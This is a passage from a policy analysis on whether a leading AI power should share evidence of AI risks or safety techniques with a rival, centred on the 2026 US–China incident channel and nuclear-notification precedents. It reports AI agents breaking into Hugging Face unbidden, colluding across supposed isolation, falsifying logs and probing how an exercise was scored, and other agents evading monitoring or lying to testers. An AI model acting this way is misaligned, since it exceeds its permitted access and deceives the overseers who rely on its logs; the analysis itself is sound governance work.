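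The 10 reconsidered flaws suggest that a secret may lose much of its value within a year, so officials who withhold a test result showing danger could set a date to review that decision. AI may shorten the useful life of such secrets. In an abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway describes growing tension between using software flaws and fixing them as AI learns to find them in both the United States and China. If a rival had a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a flaw, the secret would have a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the monthly chance of discovery were 25 per cent, the secret's chance of lasting a year would fall to 3 per cent.

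The leader cannot always share a safety technique without revealing the evidence behind it. When a company publishes a software fix, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who has not updated. A new safeguard for an AI model can likewise reveal the fault it was meant to correct. The leader would therefore want to install the safeguard in its own systems before sharing it, much as a software company tries to have a fix ready before it describes the flaw.

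The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process weighs one government's interests. It was not designed to judge whether a rival would become more careful, and an official who knew only how to protect American networks might see no reason to warn Beijing.

### Whether evidence really costs less than techniques

The usual argument is that a warning tells the rival about a problem, while a technique helps the rival build something. This holds for a short account of a misalignment finding. If Beijing is told that a model lied to its testers in 12 per cent of trials, it learns very little about American training methods. A new training method, by contrast, can still be useful several model generations later, after the leader has replaced the model that lied.

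But the argument fails when the evidence describes a weakness that the leader still has. The fault in the ministry's news summariser, the log of an agent evading a company's monitoring, and the results of attacks on real defences could all help a rival do harm immediately. A general technique, such as letting agents reach only approved network addresses, would reveal far less. American agencies have already published that advice, so sharing it with China would reveal nothing new.

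Sharing evidence can also reveal more when the rival demands proof. A one-sentence capability result reveals little, but a sceptical reader may want to see the test method and then the logs. Once the leader has shared those, it has revealed its elicitation methods, as well as whatever the rival can infer from the size of its lead. This is consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' assessment that evaluations carry a higher risk than protocols.

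Some techniques are simple enough to share safely. Bucknall and colleagues note that when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s, it could explain them without revealing sensitive information about its own weapons. Sharing evidence of danger, such as a report that a specific Soviet weapon had a faulty lock, would have revealed to Moscow that someone had been close enough to examine the weapon.

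Evidence about the rival's AI has the same problem only if the leader obtained it secretly. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* describes how its researchers tested American and Chinese models in simulated crises. The Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. CSIS could publish this without endangering a spy because the researchers had obtained it by questioning the models themselves. A stolen report on how a Chinese military model behaved in the same crises would be much more useful to Chinese commanders, but sharing it would put Washington's sources at much greater risk.

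Even open testing can reveal a little. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the British and American testing institutes jointly assessed the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download. Its developer, Moonshot, could run the same tests and compare scores. If the institutes got much more out of K3 than Moonshot's own testers did, Moonshot could use the difference to gauge Western elicitation skill. The institutes could reveal less by reporting only which dangerous tasks K3 completed with simple, widely known methods.

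## Incident reports and the US–China channel of 2026

Anyone can test a downloadable model, but when an AI system breaks into a computer in another country, the company that ran it usually has most of the facts, and that country can learn them quickly only if someone shares them. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for sharing such facts.

### What the two governments agreed

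President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American text says the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same but uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

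Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

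The two sides had held an AI dialogue a few days before the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within their regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said either side should be able to warn the other promptly. He also expected the two governments to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them.

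Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump said that safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", were positive. Asked what this meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

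The leaders' meeting was separate from the promised AI dialogue. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November, and a Caixin article of 24 November still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether officials met as planned. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Element | Where it comes from | Evidence or technique |
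|---|---|---|
| Channel for incidents | Both September texts | Evidence, as incident reports |
| Exchange of views on risks | Both September texts | Mostly evidence |
| Exchange of views on benefits | Both September texts | Neither |
| Practices for testing models before release | Bessent, 10 November | Technique |
| Practices for keeping humans in command | Bessent, 10 November | Technique |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Neither, since it limits how each side uses AI |

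The September agreement is therefore mainly about evidence, and safety techniques appear only in Bessent's stated expectations. RAND had recommended roughly this order in its 2025 commentary, preferring talks on incident reporting and risk management to technical cooperation. Testing practices are riskier to share because good tests of hacking skill can also be used as training material.

How far Bessent's plan departs from RAND's advice depends on what he meant by "best practices". A list saying that developers should test for hacking skills, and how long before release, would reveal almost nothing, while the tests themselves would reveal much more. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare these requirements without exchanging any tests.

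### What a working channel needs

A working channel needs companies that report incidents, an agreed threshold for passing the reports on, people who understand them, and protection for their contents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that domestic reporting has to come first.

The American government does not yet require AI developers to report control incidents. Its October guidance asks them to, but they can decline. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires reports, but developers have 15 days in most cases, and the reports go to the state government. A hotline is of little use in a crisis if Washington learns of the incident two weeks later. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule should cover an agent that breaks into a Chinese network, but perhaps not one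 that escapes inside a laboratory and does no damage.

Some Chinese negotiators seem to want firm rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, draws on a conversation with someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It says the November talks should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a side fails to report. The September texts don't address any of these questions.

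The threshold for sending a notice is hard to set because AI systems misbehave so often. OpenAI's September pause followed tens of thousands of problematic incidents. If there were 20,000 and only one in a thousand justified a notice, Beijing would still receive 20 notices about one company. Officials who received that many might stop reading them carefully.

Experts also expect different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical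 infrastructure.

The July break-in at Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models shows how much the choice matters.

| Possible trigger | Would the break-in have qualified? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not |
| An accident during AI research (Sisson) | Yes, but not as an urgent matter for the two leaders |
| A threat to national security (the American proposal) | Unclear |

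A high threshold for reporting would keep the channel free for emergencies, but it would exclude most near-misses, from which a rival can learn a good deal even though they do little harm. The two governments could instead set a high threshold for immediate alerts and a lower one for a report every few months. They should also avoid copying the American definition of a control incident, which leaves out cases where a hacker tricked the AI agent. A Chinese hospital whose computers had stopped working would need help before anyone knew whether a hacker was involved.

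Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The obvious American candidate is CAISSI, which in November had a small budget and no permanent head. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would staff each end of the line. A diplomat could pass on a message at any hour, but probably couldn't say whether the AI agents involved were still running.

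Triolo also believes that the better the channel protects sensitive information, the longer it will last. A company will be reluctant to report if its government might give its logs to a competitor, and a government will be reluctant if the other side might publish the report to embarrass it. The two sides could agree that the recipient may use a notice to protect its own systems but not publish it or pass it to a third country. Neither could easily enforce this rule, though a side that broke it might receive less information next time.

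Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreement. He says China thinks it can still catch up, so competition complicates any talks on cooperation. But he thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but said even a modest agreement could be something to build on.

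### Hugging Face as a hypothetical notification

If the channel had existed in July 2026, Washington could have used it to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

The American government could not have explained the attack before OpenAI understood it, a week after it ended. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Chinese officials might have spent that week investigating an attack from American computers while American officials truthfully said they knew nothing about it. The American officials would have been wise to say they were still checking, because a flat denial on 16 July would have looked like a lie four days later.

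A first alert on 20 July could have been very short. It would have stated that an American company's agents had entered Hugging Face without instructions from the company or the government, when this happened, whether the company had contained them, and whom to call. Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face, so their engineers could have checked that nobody had altered their files. Beijing would have learned little about OpenAI's systems from the alert, except that its agents could do this and its containment had failed.

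A summary some weeks later would explain what kind of failure it was. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, published many of the relevant facts on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the exercise was scored. This summary is the part most likely to change a Chinese developer's beliefs, because it shows agents working together against their operator's rules outside a staged test.

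The summary would also help that developer repair its own systems. An engineer who reads that agents falsified their logs can move her company's logs to a computer the agents cannot reach. She has learned a simple safety technique from the evidence, and the leader would find it hard to share one without the other.

A full technical report would contain the complete logs, the flaws the agents exploited, their instructions and software, and the gaps in monitoring that let them continue. Chinese engineers could use it to reproduce the failure and test a remedy. An intelligence agency could use it to attack any American company with the same gaps, and a developer could study how the agents worked together so effectively. Washington would have to withhold the report at least until companies had closed the gaps, and could then remove the most sensitive details before sharing it.

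| Layer | Warns the rival | Helps it repair its own systems | Exposes the leader's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Yes, within hours of the discovery | A little, by telling it where to look | Very little |
| Later summary | Yes, about the general danger | Yes, through general lessons | Some, such as how long the problem went unnoticed |
| Full technical report | Too late for an urgent warning | Most | Most |

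OpenAI and METR published much of this themselves, so by the end of August an official summary would have added little. The government could have helped most in the five weeks before those reports appeared, or after an incident the company kept secret.

### Notifying nuclear accidents after 1971

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war in September 1971. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. They had to announce missile launches in advance if the missile would leave national territory in the other's direction. Either side could ask for information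 about other unexplained nuclear incidents. They would send urgent messages mainly over the hotline set up in 1963.

The agreement was almost entirely about the two sides notifying each other. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own protection against unauthorized use "as it deems necessary", but neither had to show the other how, so they could cooperate on accidents without revealing how their weapons worked.

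The two countries reported only some of the incidents that the agreement seems to cover. In October 1986 an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic. The Soviet leadership told Washington the next day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But in November 1979, computers at an American warning centre showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario. Washington appears not to have told Moscow before the press reported it, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely indicated American missile launches, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s.

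Officials could argue that they did not have to report the false alarms because they recognised them as errors before anyone acted. A government may also keep quiet about a false alarm because it reveals a fault in its warning system. An AI incident can reveal a similar fault, so if the channel lets each side judge which incidents are serious, each may report accidents the other can see but leave out many that it can't.

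### The convention that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. The United States and China both belong to it.

The convention applies when a nuclear accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, either directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must immediately report the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply further details, such as the assumed cause, the amount released, weather conditions and radiation measurements,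 and update them as events develop. Each country must also keep a contact point available at all hours. Countries don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but may do so voluntarily.

This is much closer to what an AI channel would need than the September texts are. It states a threshold and lists the contents of a report, mostly information a neighbour needs to protect its people. A neighbour can decide whether to keep children indoors without knowing how the reactor was built. An AI report might include the systems affected, whether the agents were still active, and what other operators should disconnect.

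Countries have used the convention, as Japan did when it reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it has not ended secrecy. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear plant, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The radiation was too weak to endanger people in the rest of Europe, so a government could have argued that the duty to report didn't apply.

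Other countries could at least detect the ruthenium. An AI system that copies files from one company to another leaves no airborne trace for them to detect, and its victim may not notice. A state is less likely to be caught hiding an AI incident than a large radiation leak, so domestic reporting matters more for AI.

| | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| What had to be reported | Nuclear-weapon incidents, warning-system alarms and certain missile launches | Nuclear accidents that could send dangerous radiation abroad |
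| Main purpose | To stop one side mistaking an accident for an attack | To let other countries protect their people |
| Was it reported? | K-219 was, but apparently not the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 | Fukushima was, but nobody reported the source of the 2017 ruthenium |

### Preventing a war and slowing a programme

Notices under the 1971 agreement were meant to prevent a misunderstanding, not to persuade the other side to build fewer missiles. Much of the interest in the AI channel comes from the same fear of misunderstanding. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina has the same worry about malfunctioning systems. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington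 would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

A notice only partly solves this problem, because an attacker could claim its attack was an accident. A notice is most believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since an attacker would seldom reveal its own operation. Suppose Beijing finds American agents in a Chinese power company's network and would normally put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. Suppose it also believes there is a 70 per cent chance that Washington would report an accident in time, but only a 10 per cent chance that it would report its own attack.

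| What Beijing receives | Estimated chance of a deliberate attack |
|---|---|
| No notice, and no channel through which to expect one | 40% |
| A notice before it finds the agents | 9% |
| No notice, although a channel exists | 67% |

The channel can make an accident look worse if American officials stay silent. They would have nothing to report if the company responsible did not yet understand what its agents had done, as happened at OpenAI for a week in July, and Chinese officials might read their silence as guilt. Faster domestic reporting would reduce this danger. So would a rule requiring each side to reply promptly to questions about an incident, even if only to say that it was still investigating.

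An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings, modelled partly on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea, so that officials know each other before a crisis. The officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange information routinely, and review incidents afterwards.

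Evidence meant to slow a rival's AI programme has to reach different people and answer different questions from a warning meant to prevent retaliation. An officer deciding whether to retaliate needs to know within hours whether an intrusion was deliberate. An official deciding whether to delay a new model needs to know how often such failures happen, why, and whether they would affect Chinese systems, and can wait a month for good answers. The Soviet Union made both kinds of disclosure after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Its announcement on 28 April alerted neighbours that something had happened. Other countries could learn about reactor safety from the detailed report that Soviet experts gave the IAEA in August, which put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 the IAEA's advisers revised their account to give more weight to faults in the reactor's design. The Soviet Union was still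 running reactors of that design in 1986, so it had reason to play those faults down.

Enmity also affects the two purposes differently. In the extended Stafford model, evidence of danger has no effect when both sides fear defeat so much that they would deploy their best systems anyway. An accident notice could still help such enemies, because both would want to avoid a war neither intended.

One channel might serve both purposes over time. 玉渊谭天 argues that without a system for reporting incidents, nobody can build up the record of cases needed to understand how the risks are changing. Chinese officials would learn little about the general danger from a single notice about an escaped agent, but 30 notices over two years might show them that escapes became more common as models improved. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly favours a regular exchange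 of information and research between technical experts over a negotiation to trade concessions.

Brookings also suggests keeping any talks on export controls separate, but this is difficult because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for the United States, defended the restrictions that week, Reuters reports. Chinese officials would therefore hear any American warning about dangerous models from someone who also wants to limit the chips China can buy.

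## Sharing the evidence but withholding the remedy

Chinese officials who believed an American warning would probably ask what American companies were doing about the danger. If those companies had a remedy, Washington would have to decide whether to hand it over. It could share the evidence, the remedy, both or neither.

### Four options in the race model

Adding mistaken beliefs to the race model by Stafford and colleagues gives a rough comparison. As in the earlier example, the leader starts one knowledge level ahead. Both states think full deployment has a 15 per cent risk of disaster, when it is really 22. Sharing the leader's evidence corrects that belief completely. The safety technique cuts the risk of full deployment by a quarter, to 16.5 per cent, though a state that has not seen the evidence thinks it falls to about 11. The risk of the limited version stays at 5 per cent. Each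 state acts on the risk it believes in, and the two settle on the safest equilibrium available. Neither uses the technique unless the leader shares it.

| What the leader shares | Disaster, enmity 0.3 | Disaster, enmity 0.6 | Rival wins, enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.5% | 23.5% | 2% |
| Evidence only | 3.7% | 23.5% | 20% |
| Technique only | 17.7% | 17.7% | 2% |
| Both | 17.7% | 17.7% | 2% |

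These percentages come from solving the extended model and do not appear in the paper. The top row would be the same if only the rival were mistaken.

At an enmity of 0.3, sharing evidence alone works best because it makes both states wait, and adding the technique tempts them to stop waiting. At an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy fully whatever they believe, so only the technique lowers the risk. The choice between sharing evidence and sharing a technique therefore depends on whether risk can deter the rival.

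Evidence that persuades both sides to wait weakens the leader's position, because it gives the rival time to catch up. The rival's chance of winning rises from 2 per cent when neither waits to 20 per cent when both do. If neither waits, the leader usually settles the race before the rival gets a turn.

The low-enmity results depend on the assumptions. If the states settled on a more reckless equilibrium, sharing evidence alone would leave the risk of disaster at about 10 per cent, which is still lower than under the other options. If the technique cut the risk of full deployment by a fifth instead of a quarter, an informed rival would still wait while it was behind. Sharing both would then leave the risk of disaster at about 9 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for sharing the technique alone.

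Evidence of a high enough risk can also deter a more hostile rival. At an enmity of 0.6, the rival holds back if it believes that full deployment is more than about 30 per cent likely to cause a disaster. If the true figure were 32 per cent, sharing the evidence alone would cut the overall risk from 34 to 11 per cent, while sharing the technique alone would cut it only to 26 per cent.

The table also assumes that a leader withholding the technique doesn't use it, which is unlikely. If the leader does use it, sharing only the evidence cuts the overall risk at an enmity of 0.3 by about half, from 17.9 to 9.6 per cent, because the leader has less reason to hold back its own systems. At an enmity of 0.6, nothing the leader shares changes the risk by more than a fraction of a percentage point, though the model ignores accidents after one side has won.

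### Working out the remedy from the evidence

The leader can withhold a remedy only as long as the rival cannot find it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find remedies for ten kinds of misalignment, including deception. The agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements also carried over to a test the agents had not trained for, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

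For failures like these, a good test and capable agents may be enough to find a remedy. A rival that receives the test to check an American claim can also use it as a target for its own agents. Chen and colleagues found that starting the agents off with human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. If that holds more widely, an American remedy may be worth less to a rival than its inventors think.

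But this result covers failures that researchers already know how to measure. A single case of an agent escaping its test environment gives a rival much less to work with. A rival with weaker agents might also get worse results. And a better test score may not mean a safer model, although the longer conversations and the unseen test make it less likely that the agents had merely taught the models to pass the tests.

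The test that makes the leader's claim of danger believable also makes the remedy easier to find. The leader can most easily share evidence without revealing the remedy when nobody can measure the danger well, but that is also when a sceptical rival is hardest to persuade.

The kind of remedy matters too. Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that features of nuclear safety technologies affect whether one state can help another with them. Something similar probably applies to AI. An engineer could easily guess the fix for falsified logs, but would find it much harder to reconstruct a monitoring system that another company had spent two years adjusting.

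RAND adds that a lead of a few months would be worth more if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. Automated research could therefore make each month of secrecy more valuable, but it could also shorten the time a secret lasts.

### What a warned rival does without the remedy

A rival that believes the warning but has no remedy can pause, look for a remedy itself, or deploy anyway. In the race model, a state that waits keeps learning, so pausing and researching are the same choice. A real company might pause and learn nothing useful. A company is more likely to wait if it expects to find a remedy in two months rather than two years.

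The leader could encourage research by saying that a remedy exists without describing it. Chinese engineers would then know that the search could succeed. But they would also learn that American companies might soon deploy the system, which would give them a reason to hurry.

The rival may ask for the remedy, and a refusal could undermine the warning. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that Beijing protested against American "restrictions and pressure" at the Geneva talks. Chinese officials could easily count a withheld remedy among those restrictions. Zhou Hongyi reacted similarly to the halt in Mythos exports.

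An honest government might also refuse to share a remedy, so a refusal does not prove bad faith. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that the warning is honest, and that a dishonest government would refuse 90 per cent of the time. If they think an honest government would refuse 60 per cent of the time, a refusal lowers their estimate of the chance that the warning is honest to 40 per cent. If they think an honest government would refuse only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 18 per cent.

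Washington would therefore do better to explain its policy before anyone asks. It could say, for example, that it never shares training methods that also improve a model's general abilities, even with allies. It could also make the relationship less one-sided by asking for something useful in return. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and that the United States could learn from the experience.

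### The case for giving both

The strongest argument for sharing the remedy is that the leader may suffer from the rival's accident. Yet experienced nuclear states have only sometimes helped others with nuclear safety, even though, as Ding points out, an accidental detonation anywhere threatens peace everywhere.

Dangerous technology has escaped its owners' control before. Stafford and colleagues mention cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government and used, and pathogens that escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. If a Chinese AI agent broke into American hospitals because of a fault that American engineers already knew how to fix, it would be hard to justify having sent Beijing only a description of the fault.

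Another argument comes from software security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits to publish until a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The public therefore usually hears about the flaw and the fix together.

However, the finder usually supplies only the evidence, and the maker writes the fix. If American testers find a fault in a Chinese model, they can do the same by telling the developer privately and leaving the repair to its engineers. The comparison supports sharing a remedy more clearly when both countries' models have the same fault. In 2017 researchers told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that together affected most modern processors. Several large technology companies then worked on fixes before the public announcement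 in January 2018. Leaving one of them out would have exposed its customers once the flaws were public.

An AI safety technique can also make a system more powerful and lead its owner to use it for something more dangerous, which a software fix rarely does. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement in safety might convince governments that these weapons are ready while they are still quite dangerous.

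A strategist in Washington could add that the leader should weigh the risk of defeat as well as the risk of disaster. If defeat were as bad as a disaster, the relevant figure would be the chance of either one. At an enmity of 0.3, that chance is about 25 per cent if the leader shares nothing, 23 per cent if it shares the evidence and 20 per cent if it shares the technique. Sharing the evidence no longer looks like much of an improvement. A government that feared defeat this much would also be unlikely to wait, and its haste would cancel most of the benefit of sharing the evidence.

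Who is right depends largely on how much more the rival would use its systems if they were safer. If the chance of an accident rises in proportion to use, a technique that makes each use 25 per cent safer lowers the total risk unless use grows by a third or more. A technique that makes each use 50 per cent safer allows use to double without raising the total risk. A company whose chatbot already has most of the customers it will ever get is unlikely to increase use that much, so the argument from shared harm is strong, provided that the technique adds little capability. The strategist has a better case when the rival has kept a weapon out of service, because any use would then add to the risk.

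The leader should also consider whether an accident would spread beyond the rival's borders, and how soon the rival would find the technique anyway. If Chinese engineers are a month away from finding it, refusing to share it protects very little and may reduce Washington's credibility.

### What to release first

A leader that is unsure what kind of rival it faces has good reason to share the evidence first, because it can still share the technique later but cannot take it back once shared. In the low-enmity example, sharing the technique first leaves the risk at 17.7 per cent, and sharing the evidence afterwards does not lower it.

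American diplomacy in September 2026 began in roughly this order. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or non-state hackers. Remedies against those hackers may be easier to share than most, because neither government wants criminals to have its models.

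In the race model, giving the rival the technique as a reward for acting on the evidence could undo the benefit. A rival that has slowed down because of the danger may speed up again when full deployment becomes somewhat safer. Under the model, there is more reason to send the technique to a rival that has ignored the warning, since it is going to deploy anyway. But as a regular policy this would be disastrous, because any rival that wanted American techniques would learn to ignore American warnings.

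The leader could avoid some of this problem by rewarding caution with techniques for the safer, limited version of a system. For instance, if a Chinese company had delayed an agent with full internet access, the leader might help it with an agent that could reach only approved addresses. The improvement would have to be large, because small ones can backfire in limited versions too.

The leader could also make the exchange explicit. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is within certain limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar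 bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

The leader in such an exchange has to know whether the rival has held back. It can see a delayed product launch but can't easily see whether training has stopped. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research a suitable area for rivals to cooperate in, so the two states could work on ways to check each other's restraint before exchanging any techniques.

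Waiting for the rival to act is a poor plan if it already runs the dangerous system and cannot easily switch it off. Suppose a Chinese power company uses an AI controller with a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident each month, and an American technique would halve that chance. Withholding the technique for six months would raise the chance of an accident in that time by nearly 6 percentage points. The leader should send the warning and the remedy together unless the remedy would lead to much wider use of such controllers.
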